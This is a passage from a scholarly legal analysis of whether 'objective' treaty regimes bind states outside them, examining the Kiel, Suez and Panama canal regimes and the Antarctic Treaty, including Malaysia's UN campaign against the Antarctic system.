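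The judges awarded France about 141,000 of the roughly 174,000 francs originally claimed, plus interest. Three of the twelve dissented, including Max Huber, who had helped write the Åland report.

#### What Russia lost

In *Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking* (1923), the German judge Walther Schücking, another dissenter, argued that Germany still owed Russia all the duties of a neutral toward a belligerent, because Russia had not joined the Treaty of Versailles. The law of neutrality forbids a neutral state to let a belligerent's convoys cross its territory. Schücking counted the *Wimbledon*'s cargo as a convoy, even though a private ship carried it, because the Polish state owned the munitions and was both sender and recipient. He added that states cannot validly promise each other to violate the rights of third parties.

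This argument applies the pacta tertiis rule on Russia's behalf, and the majority's only real answer is the rule about dedicated waterways. If that rule exists, Russia had no right to have the canal closed to arms bound for Poland. The treaty changed the canal's status, and general law then changed what Germany owed to states at war, much as a cession changes whose jurisdiction outsiders have to respect. Russia's consent would not matter, because the treaty itself put no duty on Russia.

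Schücking doubted that the rule existed. The only precedents were Suez and Panama, and he thought both differed from Kiel. Treaties had neutralized those two canals (Panama less completely), while the treaty on Kiel had only opened the canal to foreign ships. The Panama precedent also covered less than three years of war before the United States joined in. He was probably right that this was weak evidence of a general opinion. The rule is still sensible, because without it the owner of an open canal would have to choose, in every foreign war, between breaking its promise to let ships through and breaking its duties as a neutral.

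The Kiel regime lasted until November 1936, when Hitler's government renounced the Versailles treaty's clauses on German waterways, including the canal. Other governments did little beyond protesting. If Article 380 had created an objective status, Germany could not have ended it alone. The Åland jurists would have added that a regime can survive a breach that other states tolerate, but that is hard to maintain after ninety years. Foreign merchant ships still use the canal, but their use is equally consistent with a continuing right and with German permission.

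### Suez: free passage and the Israeli ships

Nine powers agreed on the Suez regime at Constantinople on 29 October 1888. They included the Ottoman Empire, then sovereign over Egypt, and Europe's great powers, but not the United States. The canal was to be open in war and peace to merchant ships and warships of any flag.

In the *Convention respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal*, as published by the European history archive CVCE, the rules for ships cover any belligerent, signatory or not, unlike most of the promises to leave the canal alone. A belligerent's warships may take on only the stores they strictly need, and may not stay at Port Said or Suez for more than 24 hours except in distress. They must also wait 24 hours after an enemy ship has left before sailing. No belligerent may land troops or munitions in the canal, except in limited numbers at the canal's ports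 if the way is accidentally blocked.

"The High Contracting Parties" promise not to interfere with the canal's free use, to respect its works and to commit no act of hostility there. The ban on blockading the canal is in general terms, so not every duty is expressly limited to the parties. But in Article XVI the parties also undertook to tell other states about the convention and invite them to join it. That makes sense if they thought outsiders could already use the canal but had not yet made these promises.

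The regime's longest dispute involved Israel, which was not a party to the 1888 convention. After the war of 1948, Egypt barred Israeli ships from the canal and searched other ships for goods bound for Israel. Egypt did not rely much on Israel's status as an outsider, because it thought it had a better argument. It argued that the 1949 armistice had suspended the war without ending it, so Egypt was still entitled to defend itself. It also relied on Article X of the convention, which allows measures for the defence of Egypt.

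The text weakens Egypt's case. Article X permits defence measures despite four named articles, but the article on free passage is not one of them. Under Article XI, such measures "shall not interfere with the free use of the Canal". In practice, though, passage had never been as free as the text required. Britain controlled the canal during both world wars and kept enemy ships out. The judges in the *Wimbledon* case had also said that the territorial sovereign's right of self-defence was reserved "up to a certain point", but they did not say what that point was.

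On 1 September 1951 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 95, which called on Egypt to end its restrictions on shipping and goods passing through the Suez Canal, wherever they were bound. The Council relied mostly on grounds other than the 1888 convention, so the resolution is weak evidence that an outsider such as Israel held rights under that treaty. It found that the armistice was permanent, that neither side could therefore reasonably claim to be an active belligerent, and that Egypt was abusing the right to visit and search ships. It also mentioned the harm to countries that had no part in the conflict. The Council never said that Israel held a right under the convention, and alluded to the treaty only by mentioning "international conventions in force". Egypt did not comply where Israel was concerned.

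In July 1956 Egypt nationalized the company that ran the canal. Britain and France treated this as a threat to free passage, and that autumn they and Israel invaded Egypt. Egypt responded by blocking the canal with sunken ships. Under Article XIV of the convention, the parties' engagements would not end with the company's concession, so Egypt could take over the company and still owe every user free passage.

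In a declaration of 24 April 1957, registered with the United Nations, Egypt undertook to keep respecting the terms and spirit of the 1888 convention. Nobody therefore had to decide whether Egypt, an Ottoman province in 1888, would have inherited the convention anyway, as Finland had perhaps inherited the ban on fortifying Åland. Egypt also agreed that the International Court could settle disputes about the convention, but only those between parties to the convention. An outsider could send its ships through the canal, but it could not use this clause to take Egypt to court if Egypt stopped them.

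Israel eventually gained passage through separate agreements. Under a 1975 agreement, Egypt let through non-military cargoes to and from Israel, and the 1979 peace treaty gave Israeli ships free passage on the basis of the 1888 convention, "applying to all nations". That phrase suggests that Israel had the right all along. If so, the right had been of little use to it for thirty years, and a promise Egypt made directly to Israel ended the ban.

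### Panama: why ask states to sign?

In the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901, Britain and the United States agreed that a canal built under American auspices would be open to all nations that observed the treaty's rules. Colombia, which was then sovereign in Panama, was not a party. Schweisfurth uses Panama to show why the territorial sovereign must take part in any regime for an area, and by that test the 1901 treaty could not have created one. The United States got its rights in the territory from newly independent Panama in 1903.

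In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from tolls. Britain protested that this broke the equality rule in the 1901 treaty, and Congress repealed the exemption two years later. Other shipping nations benefited without having to show that they had rights of their own.

The present regime comes from one of the two treaties that Panama and the United States signed in 1977 to transfer the canal to Panama. In that treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1980), Panama declares that the canal is permanently neutral and open to peaceful transit by ships of all nations on equal terms. Ships must pay tolls, follow the canal's rules and commit no hostile act while in the canal. Foreign warships may pass without inspection. US and Panamanian warships may go to the front of the queue in an emergency,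 which is a small departure from "entire equality".

The two governments also promised to sponsor a protocol that any state could join. It has three articles, which the Dutch treaty gazette Tractatenblad printed in full in *Verdrag inzake de permanente neutraliteit en exploitatie van het Panamakanaal* (1984). A state that joins acknowledges the canal's neutrality and agrees to "observe and respect" it in war and peace. It also agrees to make sure ships on its register strictly follow the rules.

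The treaty already opens the canal to every state, whether or not it joins the protocol, so the protocol's main effect is to obtain duties from outsiders. It closely fits Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, which requires each outside state to accept such duties in writing. If the canal's neutrality already bound every state, Panama and the United States would seem to have had little need for the protocol.

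That does not prove that outsiders are free of obligations. States often write down obligations they already have, either to remove doubt or to please a partner. The Swiss government gave this view some support in May 2026. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council approves accession to the Protocol to the Treaty* (2026), countries that sign undertake to observe the canal's neutrality, yet joining creates no new rights or obligations for Switzerland. This could mean that Switzerland was already bound. It could equally mean that Switzerland had no plans to attack the canal and that Swiss ships already had to obey its rules to get through. The statement comes from a press release and may be there to reassure voters, so it is not strong evidence of what the government thinks the law is.

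Brazil was more careful when it acceded in 2025. The text of its accession, published by Planalto, the Brazilian presidency, includes a note that Brazil understands both the treaty and the protocol to require application compatible with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Brazil would have had less reason to add this note if it had thought its accession was merely symbolic.

Joining the protocol gives a state little control over the regime. As an article in El Faro del Canal points out, the treaty stays in force until Panama and the United States agree to replace or end it. The protocol's members have therefore promised to respect a regime that two other states could, on the face of it, abolish. Members might reply that the canal is supposed to be *permanently* neutral, and that under Article 37 the parties cannot withdraw a right they meant to be irrevocable, but states that never joined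 could make the same argument.

#### The states that have not joined

The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, in *Protocol to the Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation*, gives dates for 28 accessions between 1979 and 1986. Egypt joined in 1981 and Israel in 1983, so two states that had fought over the Suez Canal both promised to respect the Panama Canal's neutrality. By May 2026, more than 40 states had joined, and Austria, Switzerland and Portugal had announced that they would follow, according to The Star's *Panama encourages dialogue and bridge-building at UN as canal tensions with China* (2026).

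Panama has been campaigning for new members. Newsroom Panama's *The Panama Canal Neutrality Treaty* links the campaign to growing international tension. Switzerland deposited its accession on 21 July 2026 (ABC Color, *Suiza deposita en la OEA su adhesión al Tratado de Neutralidad*, 2026), and Singapore followed on 5 November (Newsroom Panama, *Singapore Joins Panama Canal Neutrality Treaty*, 2026). Panama's foreign minister invited India in person on 20 July, renewing a request that dates back to at least May 2025 (PortNews, *Panama asks India to join Panama Canal neutrality treaty*).

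Fundación Andrés Bello's *Panama requests China's accession to the Canal Neutrality Treaty* (2022) described China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the Panama Canal's neutrality arrangement. China agreed that year to consider joining. In September 2026 Panama was still asking it to join, and China's ambassador replied that the canal was Panamanian and that China supported its permanent neutrality, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá y China fijan posiciones sobre la neutralidad del Canal* (2026).

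China therefore praises the regime but does not sign. After the *North Sea* judgment, a court would be slow to find that China had informally bound itself to a regime it could have joined. China has had decades to join and several invitations, so an ambassador's friendly remark probably adds no legal duty. The remark would still embarrass China if it later argued that the canal's neutrality did not concern it.

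#### The American claim and the ports

The biggest recent challenge to the regime came from the United States, one of the two states that created it. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Donald Trump said that China was operating the canal and that the United States was taking it back. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, rejected both statements. The complaint about China largely concerned ports. CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong company, ran container terminals at Balboa and Cristóbal, near either end of the canal, while the Panama Canal Authority, a Panamanian public body, ran the canal itself.

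Nothing in the 1977 treaty lets the United States take the canal back. Since the end of 1999, only Panama may operate it or keep military forces in Panamanian territory. But when the United States ratified, it obtained an unusually broad power to respond if someone closes the canal or interferes with its operations. The United States and Panama may then each take whatever steps it considers necessary to reopen the canal, including military force in Panama. The treaty also incorporates a joint statement that American action will never be directed against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence.

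The ports are a slightly harder question than the claim to the canal, because the treaty defines the canal to include its entrances, and what happens there can affect neutrality. But a company that unloads containers is not operating the canal, and it would affect neutrality only if it obstructed ships or clearly threatened to. In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court struck down the company's concession as unconstitutional, which resolved the American complaint, at least in part, under Panama's own law.

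In April 2025 the US defense secretary and Panama's minister for canal affairs signed a declaration that, according to the Panama Canal Authority, reaffirmed Panama's sovereignty over the canal and compliance with the neutrality treaty. The United States wanted its navy to stop paying for transit, and the two governments also agreed to look for a "cost-neutral" way to compensate for services to warships. A separate memorandum on American forces in Panama caused more anger. In Newsroom Panama's *Declaration Signed Rejecting the Memorandum of Understanding Between the US and Panama*, a group including opposition politicians objected that the treaty guarantees equal treatment "without discrimination or privileges" and that no foreign forces should be present.

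The group went too far on the second point if it meant the treaty itself, because the ratification documents expressly allow the two countries to agree on stationing American forces after 1999. Its case on tolls was stronger. The treaty entitles American warships to quick passage but does not exempt them from tolls, whereas it expressly provides for toll-free passage for Colombia and Costa Rica. If Panama waived American tolls, other countries could complain of unequal treatment. It would be harder to object if the United States paid the tolls and Panama then paid a similar amount for security help, though Chinese or Indian naval officers might see no difference between the two arrangements.

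### What Article 36 leaves out

Under Article 36, a state that uses a right must keep to the conditions attached to it. This rule explains the ordinary duties of canal users well, without assuming that the treaty binds them in any other way. It is also close to Fitzmaurice's idea that use implies consent. An outsider that dislikes the terms can avoid them by sending its ships around Cape Horn or the Cape of Good Hope.

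Article 36 provides much less basis for an outsider's duties when its ships are outside the canal. The table applies the article to the duties that the three regimes seem to need. "Owner" means the state whose territory the canal crosses.

| What the outsider is supposed to do | Does Article 36 require it? | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Pay tolls and follow the canal's rules | Yes, while its ships use the canal | The owner's authority over its territory |
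| Commit no hostile act during transit | Yes | The law of neutrality, if the owner is neutral |
| Not attack the canal in peacetime | No | The UN Charter's ban on force |
| Not attack the canal in a war between other states | No | The UN Charter and the law of neutrality |
| Not attack the canal in a war with its owner | No | The laws of war, in part; a written promise; custom, if someone can prove it |
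| Put up with supplies for its enemy passing through | No | The *Wimbledon* rule on dedicated waterways, if it exists |

In most situations, a state that never uses the canal already has a duty under general law to leave it alone, because the canal is part of the territory of Egypt, Germany or Panama. It would owe the same duty for any other part of that state's territory. A special regime adds protection only where general law doesn't already provide it, and the clearest case is a war with the canal's owner. The laws of war give locks and dams some protection, but they may lose it if the owner is using the canal to move its fleet.

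The three regimes treat that case differently. The Kiel rules let Germany close the canal to its enemies. The parties to the Suez convention banned hostilities in the canal even if the Ottoman Empire was at war. Panama and the United States wanted to keep the isthmus from becoming a target in wars between other countries, so they ask each state that joins their protocol to respect the canal's neutrality in wartime. They also promised to defend the canal, but that clause settles what Panama allows the United States to do on its soil and cannot create a duty for an outsider such as China.

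Suez is the only one of the three canals where the owner has fought an outsider. It was closed from 1967 to 1975, for much of that time with Israeli troops on one bank and Egyptian troops on the other. Article 36 puts conditions on a state that is exercising a right. Israel had claimed the benefit of the 1888 convention, but Egypt had never let Israeli ships exercise that right, so Article 36 does not seem to bind Israel to the convention's ban on hostilities. Fitzmaurice's duty to respect lawful treaties might bind it instead, if that duty exists and survives a war between the state that owes it and the state that owns the canal.

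The canal treaties give little support to the strong form of the objective-regimes theory, under which Israel and every other state were bound whether or not they had consented. The parties opened the canals to all nations without asking other states' permission, but they invited outsiders to join when they wanted them to promise not to interfere with Suez or Panama.

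## Does the Antarctic Treaty bind states that have not joined?

Antarctica, unlike a canal, has no undisputed owner whose territory outsiders must respect even without a treaty. Seven states claim parts of it, many others reject those claims, and a large sector facing the Pacific is unclaimed. Under the ordinary law of territory, a state outside the Antarctic Treaty could land there without anyone's permission. Verdross thought in 1964 that the treaty's regime would in principle apply to states that did not protest, but a group of states led by Malaysia protested in the 1980s.

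### What the parties agreed

The claims caused friction in the 1950s, when Britain's overlapped with Argentina's and Chile's. A party of Argentines once fired warning shots over a British expedition, according to *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* (1986), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that strongly favoured the treaty. Britain tried to take the dispute to the International Court, but Argentina and Chile refused to accept the Court's jurisdiction, as Lefeber notes in *The Exercise of Jurisdiction in the Antarctic Region* (1990).

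In 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries that had been active in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, to negotiate a treaty. The twelve signed it on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961.

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may go there to support research. Article II protects freedom of scientific investigation, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The treaty covers everything south of 60° South but does not affect any state's rights on the high seas there.

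Article IV sets aside the question of sovereignty. A state that joins does not give up any claim, or any basis for one, and does not have to recognize any other state's. Nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and the treaty allows no new ones. Australia can therefore maintain its claim to a large part of the continent, the United States can continue not to recognize it, and both can run stations there.

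The treaty has two classes of party. The consultative parties make the decisions, and each can block any decision. They are the original twelve and any later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. Only they may appoint observers, who can enter any station at any time and inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no body that oversees how states carry it out, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, so the parties have to enforce it themselves.

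In March 2026, the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's *Parties* page listed 58 parties, of which 29 were consultative. The other 29 may attend the treaty's meetings but take no part in the decisions. The newest parties, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, joined in 2024. Of the UN's 193 members, 135 have not joined, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Iran.

### Whom does Article X bind?

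Some of the treaty's rules, such as "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only" and the ban on new claims, are written without naming who must follow them, so they sound as if they apply to everyone. The drafters were more careful in Article X, under which each party "undertakes to exert appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes.

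The words "no one" in Article X cover outsiders, but only the parties make the promise. If Indonesia started to build a naval base on the ice, Article X would require Australia and the other parties to try to stop it, but it would not put Indonesia in breach of any obligation. Article X is compatible with a duty on outsiders, although that duty would have to come from another source. Supporters of a wider reading can correctly say that a promise to prevent burglary does not imply that burglars are free to steal.

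The rules on amendments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty binds every state. Under Article XII, an amendment needs the agreement of all the consultative parties. Any other party that has not ratified it two years after it takes effect is treated as having withdrawn from the treaty. If outsiders had the same duties as members, a state that refused new duties would lose its place at the meetings but still have the same duties as members, which would be an odd result.

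Article X matters in practice because most expeditions set out from Argentina, Australia, Chile, New Zealand or South Africa, which are all parties. Each can refuse fuel and harbour services to a ship carrying weapons south without relying on a theory of objective regimes. They may not stop the ship by force on the high seas merely because its government has broken a treaty it never joined. Lefeber points out that the parties put an equivalent of Article X into their 1980 convention on marine life and their 1988 convention on minerals. They evidently still thought that securing outsiders' compliance would take some effort.

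### The case for binding everyone

The parties recognize in the preamble that it is "in the interest of all mankind" for Antarctica to remain peaceful forever. This comes close to the general interest that Waldock and Klein required. Few people would dispute the claim, since a missile base near the South Pole would be bad for nearly everyone.

Twelve governments wrote the treaty, and some states that joined later accepted its rules but were uneasy about who had made them. In declarations reproduced by the Dutch government's treaty database under *The Antartic Treaty*, Romania complained in 1971 that a treaty concerning the whole international community should be open to every state. Article XIII opens the treaty to all UN members, but other states can join only by invitation. When Uruguay joined in 1980, it proposed a "general and definitive statute on Antarctica" that would weigh the interests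 of the international community as a whole. Neither state would have had much reason to say this if it thought the twelve had already acted on behalf of all states.

A recent campaign denies that any group of states can speak for the continent. According to De Facto's *Antarctica Declaration* (2026), activists planned to sign a document in Cape Town on 1 December 2026 describing Antarctica as an autonomous legal entity equal to states. The declaration cannot bind any government, but it is a problem for anyone who infers legal authority from good intentions, since the activists also say they are acting for the common good.

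#### Silence and custom

A second argument relies on the long silence of states outside the treaty. For about twenty years after 1961, none of them mounted a sustained challenge to it. But many of today's states were still colonies in 1961, and very few had a ship that could reach the continent. Nobody would have expected them to protest, so their silence counts for little under the law of acquiescence.

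Two states went to Antarctica before joining the treaty. India sent an expedition in the 1981–82 season and joined in August 1983. Pakistan set up a summer station in 1991 and joined in 2012. Both went to do science, which general law already allowed and the treaty encouraged. Their conduct therefore does not show whether they felt bound by the treaty, since a state that only wanted to do research would have acted the same way.

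Custom is a more promising basis for binding states that have not joined. The fullest treatment is Marie Jacobsson's 1998 Lund University thesis, *The Antarctic Treaty System*. Jacobsson accepts that the pacta tertiis rule has exceptions and that some treaties may be able to create regimes valid erga omnes, but she concludes that the Antarctic Treaty does not create one. She thinks some of its provisions still bind outsiders because they express customary law or have since become part of it.

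The ban on military bases meets the *North Sea* test fairly well. It is a simple general rule, and nearly all the states it specially affects have accepted it, including the seven claimants, the United States, Russia, China and India. States have also made similar rules for other places they treat as beyond national territory. Lefeber lists the parallels in the treaties on outer space, the Moon and the law of the sea, which also require peaceful use and protect scientific research in some form.

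The behaviour of states outside the treaty is weak evidence that a customary rule binds them. Most have stayed away because Antarctica is cold, remote and expensive, and under the *Lotus* case, staying away for those reasons does not count as obeying a rule. There is also some doubt about what a customary ban on military activity would cover. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, describes ground stations that serve both research and satellite navigation, which can guide missiles as well as ships. She also reports that Chinese military specialists helped to build a radar installation at Zhongshan Station in 2007–08 and that China left this out of its report to the other parties. If the parties are not sure which equipment is military, a customary rule can probably cover only clear cases, such as a fort or a weapons test.

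Other parts of the treaty are much weaker candidates for binding non-parties. Article IV protects the positions of particular states that disagree about territorial claims, and it is hard to say what a general version of it would be. The consultative parties have long inspected one another's stations, but they all agreed to that, and it does not follow that they could inspect a station belonging to a non-party such as Indonesia.

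#### Whose continent?

Klein's theory requires the states with territorial competence to take part, but it is not clear that any state has such competence in Antarctica. The parties' best answer is that every state with a territorial claim there has joined the treaty, so whichever claimant turns out to own a given area has agreed to keep it free of military bases.

This is a good answer for the claimed sectors, at least until a claimant invites an outsider in. It doesn't work for the unclaimed sector. Nor will it persuade an outsider that considers all seven claims void, because on that view none of the parties had the authority they are dividing up. The treaty doesn't help answer that objection, since the parties agreed in Article IV not to settle whether the claims were valid.

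The consultative parties have sometimes claimed authority in their own name. In the preamble to the 1988 *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which never came into force, they referred to their "special responsibility" to ensure that "all activities in Antarctica" were consistent with the treaty. This resembles Klein's attributed competence, except that the parties attributed the competence to themselves.

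Bruno Simma, a German lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court, addressed the issue in a 1986 article, "The Antarctic Treaty as a Treaty Providing for an 'Objective Regime'". Malgosia Fitzmaurice discussed it in 2002 in a long survey of treaties and third parties. By then the question of authority had a political history, which made it harder to discuss purely as doctrine.

This question may become a practical one. Iran is not a party to the treaty, but in 2023 the commander of its navy said that Iran had property rights at the South Pole and planned to raise its flag there and carry out military and scientific work. If Iran set up a military post in the unclaimed sector, no state could complain of trespass. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, but a remote post might not involve either. The parties would have to argue that the treaty's ban on military bases had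 become customary law. Iran could reply that it had never accepted the ban and that hardly any non-party had ever been in a position to accept it.

The parties could also rely on Salerno's argument in *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* that once a treaty creates a regime important enough to the international legal order, outsiders no longer have absolute freedom in the situation it regulates. This would apply to Iran even without a rule of customary law. But it is open to the objection Schweisfurth made to the Soviet argument about the Test Ban Treaty, that importance alone does not bind a state that stays out.

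#### Persuasion as a legal theory

In the French article *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif*, Chan-Tung (2020) tries to get around these difficulties by combining the theories. Chan-Tung writes that lawyers usually regard the treaty as objective, though Jacobsson did not. These lawyers explain its effect on outsiders by a collective, an individual or a normative logic, which seem to correspond roughly to the authority of a group of states, the consent of each outsider, and the formation of a general rule. Chan-Tung uses all three instead of choosing one. Under this "cumulative" approach, an objective treaty is one that the parties can apply to outsiders indirectly, by using lawful actions to convince them to agree not to endanger the regime.

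Chan-Tung's definition describes Antarctic diplomacy very well. It gives Article X a central place and explains why the parties put so much effort into bringing doubtful states in. But it explains less about what binds an outsider than the word "objective" suggests. An outsider that is persuaded is bound because it agreed, which Article 35 or acquiescence already covers. If it is not persuaded, the parties can put pressure on it in some lawful ways, but the definition gives them no basis for claiming that it has broken the law. Schweisfurth could accept nearly all of this and still deny that objective regimes exist.

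### Malaysia takes the question to the United Nations

In September 1982 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, called in the UN General Assembly for a new international agreement on Antarctica. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the "Question of Antarctica" the following year. The Organization of African Unity and the Non-Aligned Movement both took up the cause.

The critics' main argument was that Antarctica was the common heritage of mankind. States had just written this principle into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for the deep seabed, where it means that no state can own the area and everyone should share the benefits of mining it. The treaty's defenders replied that the seabed lies beyond national jurisdiction, while seven states had claims to Antarctica. This reply was natural for Argentina, where children learned at school that their country had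 an Antarctic part, as the Heritage Foundation paper notes. It was more awkward for the United States, which recognized none of the claims. Brazil had championed common heritage for the seabed, but one of its diplomats also said that the idea should not apply automatically to Antarctica.

Malaysia and its allies also described the treaty as an exclusive club whose members were preparing to divide up the minerals. The treaty's defenders had a better reply to this charge, since any UN member could join and any party that did enough research could get a vote. India and Brazil became consultative parties in 1983, and China in 1985. The Heritage Foundation's claim that the parties represented over 80 percent of the world's population looks too high, because the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty* put the figure at 63 percent in 2021, when there were 54 parties.

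Still, the charge of exclusiveness was partly true. A poor country could join easily, but to get a vote it had to pay for a polar research programme, and it was unclear how much research was enough. Lefeber reports that the consultative parties refused the Netherlands a vote when it had been working with other countries' expeditions, and that the Dutch organized their own expedition only after the refusal. They got their vote in November 1990. Even a rich European state had misjudged the requirement, so Malaysia had reason to complain that the existing members set it.

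Many developing countries also wanted South Africa, then under apartheid, removed from the treaty. It was an original signatory with a full vote, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

The critics wanted the United Nations to take over, or at least to set up a committee on Antarctica. A West German diplomat thought such a committee would become a "slicing machine" that would cut the treaty to shreds. The parties let members without a vote attend their meetings, released documents from earlier meetings and kept UN officials better informed. The Heritage Foundation, which was unsympathetic to the campaign, says they made these concessions largely in response to criticism.

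They also stopped voting. The Assembly adopted its first two resolutions by consensus, but that broke down in 1985. Lefeber gives these results:

| Year | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 38/77 | no vote | | |
| 1984 | 39/152 | no vote | | |
| 1985 | 40/156 A | 96 | 0 | 11 |
| 1985 | 40/156 B | 92 | 0 | 14 |
| 1986 | 41/88 A | 96 | 0 | 12 |
| 1986 | 41/88 B | 119 | 0 | 8 |
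| 1987 | 42/46 B | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 1988 | 43/83 A | 100 | 0 | 6 |

The column of zeros is misleading because the treaty's members announced in each roll call that they were not taking part, except for Romania, which voted in favour, and China, which abstained. Australia's representative wrote on behalf of the parties in July 1987 that consensus was possible only on resolutions that gave "full regard to the Antarctic Treaty".

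The dispute peaked over minerals. On 2 June 1988 the consultative parties adopted their convention on mining. Six days later nineteen states, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, issued a joint statement that called Antarctica a matter of "vital interest to the international community". In August 1989 the Australian and French prime ministers issued a joint statement on the environment, and their governments' opposition kept the convention from coming into force. In 1991 the parties agreed on a protocol that banned mining. The ban removed the critics' most immediate grievance, though environmentalists did more than Malaysia to bring it about. By the mid-1990s the UN General Assembly was again adopting its resolutions on Antarctica without a vote, and it later dropped the subject.

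Malaysia joined the treaty on 31 October 2011 and accepted the protocol in 2016.

### What the protest and the accession prove

A persistent objector has to object to the rule in question, as Outsider B did when it opposed the ban on bases. Malaysia also protested in good time and kept it up for years, but it objected to who was in charge. The seabed regime that it wanted to copy also reserves the seabed for peaceful purposes, so a UN regime for Antarctica on the same model would have kept the most important rule in the 1959 treaty. If Malaysia had sent troops to the ice in 1988, it would have struggled to show that it had always opposed demilitarization.

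The campaign is therefore compatible with Jacobsson's view that some of the rules are customary law, and may even support it, because a state that demands a better manager for a peaceful Antarctica assumes that Antarctica should be peaceful.

The General Assembly votes do much more to weaken theories based on the parties' authority. The United Nations had 159 members for most of this period, and about a hundred of them voted year after year for resolutions that the parties had refused to endorse. These resolutions are only recommendations, and some governments surely voted more to oppose apartheid or to stay on good terms with Malaysia than to express a view on the law of treaties. Still, after 1985 nobody could plausibly say that the community of states had given the consultative parties the power to govern the continent on its behalf. McNair's argument from general acceptance faces the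 same problem if it has to cover the whole system of government and not just the ban on bases.

Malaysia's campaign does not settle whether a protest can free a state from an objective regime, because nobody ever tried to hold Malaysia to the treaty. Malaysia had no Antarctic base that anyone could ask it to remove. The protest got Malaysia's friends more documents and made the parties explain themselves, but these were political gains that a state can make without winning a legal argument.

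Malaysia's accession shows neither that the regime had bound it all along nor that the parties needed its signature, because membership also brings benefits. Molenaar (2021), in *Participation in the Antarctic Treaty*, lists states' reasons for joining, which include positions on sovereignty and the ability to take part in research, tourism or the use of resources. A state that already felt bound by the ban on bases might still want these. The Panama protocol, by contrast, gives a new member duties and very little else.

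Malaysia also did not have to say that it had been wrong in order to join. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces statements by Romania and Uruguay but none by Malaysia. The treaty has bound Malaysia like any other member since October 2011, but Malaysia's legal position before that date is still open to argument. Malaysia is still not a consultative party, so it has no vote in the system it criticized.

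The behaviour of the treaty's supporters is better evidence on this question than Malaysia's. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation recommended that the United States urge the critics to join. Molenaar observes that broader participation widens the treaty's application. Both make most sense if the treaty applies less fully to a state that stays outside. The drawback of a larger membership is that every new consultative party can block decisions.

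Of the nineteen states that signed the 1988 statement, only Malaysia and Pakistan have joined. The other seventeen seem to have protested little since the 1990s. Their silence could carry some legal weight if they knew what the parties were doing, but the parties have not made that easy to find out. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, describes a system that critics have long attacked for negotiating behind closed doors. After a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the parties published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima less than a month after it ended. If they keep doing this, states outside the treaty will find it harder to claim that they did not know what was happening.

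### Mining, krill and the rules added since 1959

The parties have added a great deal to the Antarctic Treaty since 1959. The case for binding outsiders is weaker for almost all of these additions than for the original treaty, though people often speak of the whole Antarctic Treaty System as though it had one legal status.

The measures that the consultative parties adopt at their meetings are the clearest example. Under Article IX, they take effect once every consultative party entitled to attend the meeting has approved them, and according to Lefeber, they then bind the consultative parties. If it takes an argument to extend such a measure to Denmark, a party to the treaty without a vote, it is hard to see how the measure could bind Nigeria, which has not joined. Nigeria's ships and scientists might have to comply if they left from a port in Chile, but only because of Chilean law.

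The mining ban has a stronger moral claim to bind outsiders. In *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, its parties said that protecting the Antarctic environment was "in the interest of mankind as a whole". But the protocol is a separate treaty, and by the Secretariat's list only 42 of the 58 parties to the Antarctic Treaty have accepted it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the sixteen that have not. It would be strange for the ban to bind outsiders through the Antarctic Treaty when it does not bind all of that treaty's parties.

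Customary law does not easily fill the gap. No state is mining in Antarctica, but this does not show that states accept a rule against it, because geologists in the 1980s already thought that any deposits there would be worthless for the foreseeable future. The consultative parties also changed their own position, agreeing in 1988 on rules under which mining could go ahead and banning it three years later. If their decisions bound every state, outsiders would have been subject first to one policy and then to its opposite, without a say in either.

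Pressure on the mining ban may come from states that are already bound by it. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any consultative party can call for a conference to review it. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from a Polish research centre, says that China's main economic interest in the region is now marine life and that it may turn to minerals after 2048. China has accepted both the treaty and the protocol, so the other parties would have to rely on those agreements rather than on the theory of objective regimes.

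Outsiders' rights are clearest for marine life. The 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life covers waters up to the Polar Front, where cold Antarctic water meets warmer seas. In places, the Front lies well north of the Antarctic Treaty's limit at 60° South. Much of this area is high seas, where every state has a right to fish under general international law. The Antarctic Treaty expressly preserved that right, so its parties can hardly rely on the treaty to take it away.

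The commission that runs the marine convention has lately had trouble making rules even for its members. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that two weeks of talks in Hobart in the autumn of 2026 produced no agreement on a new protected area, for the tenth year in a row. The members also failed to agree on better management of the krill fishery, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026). Because the commission decides by consensus, a fishing state that joins accepts the existing limits but can block new ones.

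## Must outsiders recognise an institution that most states have created?

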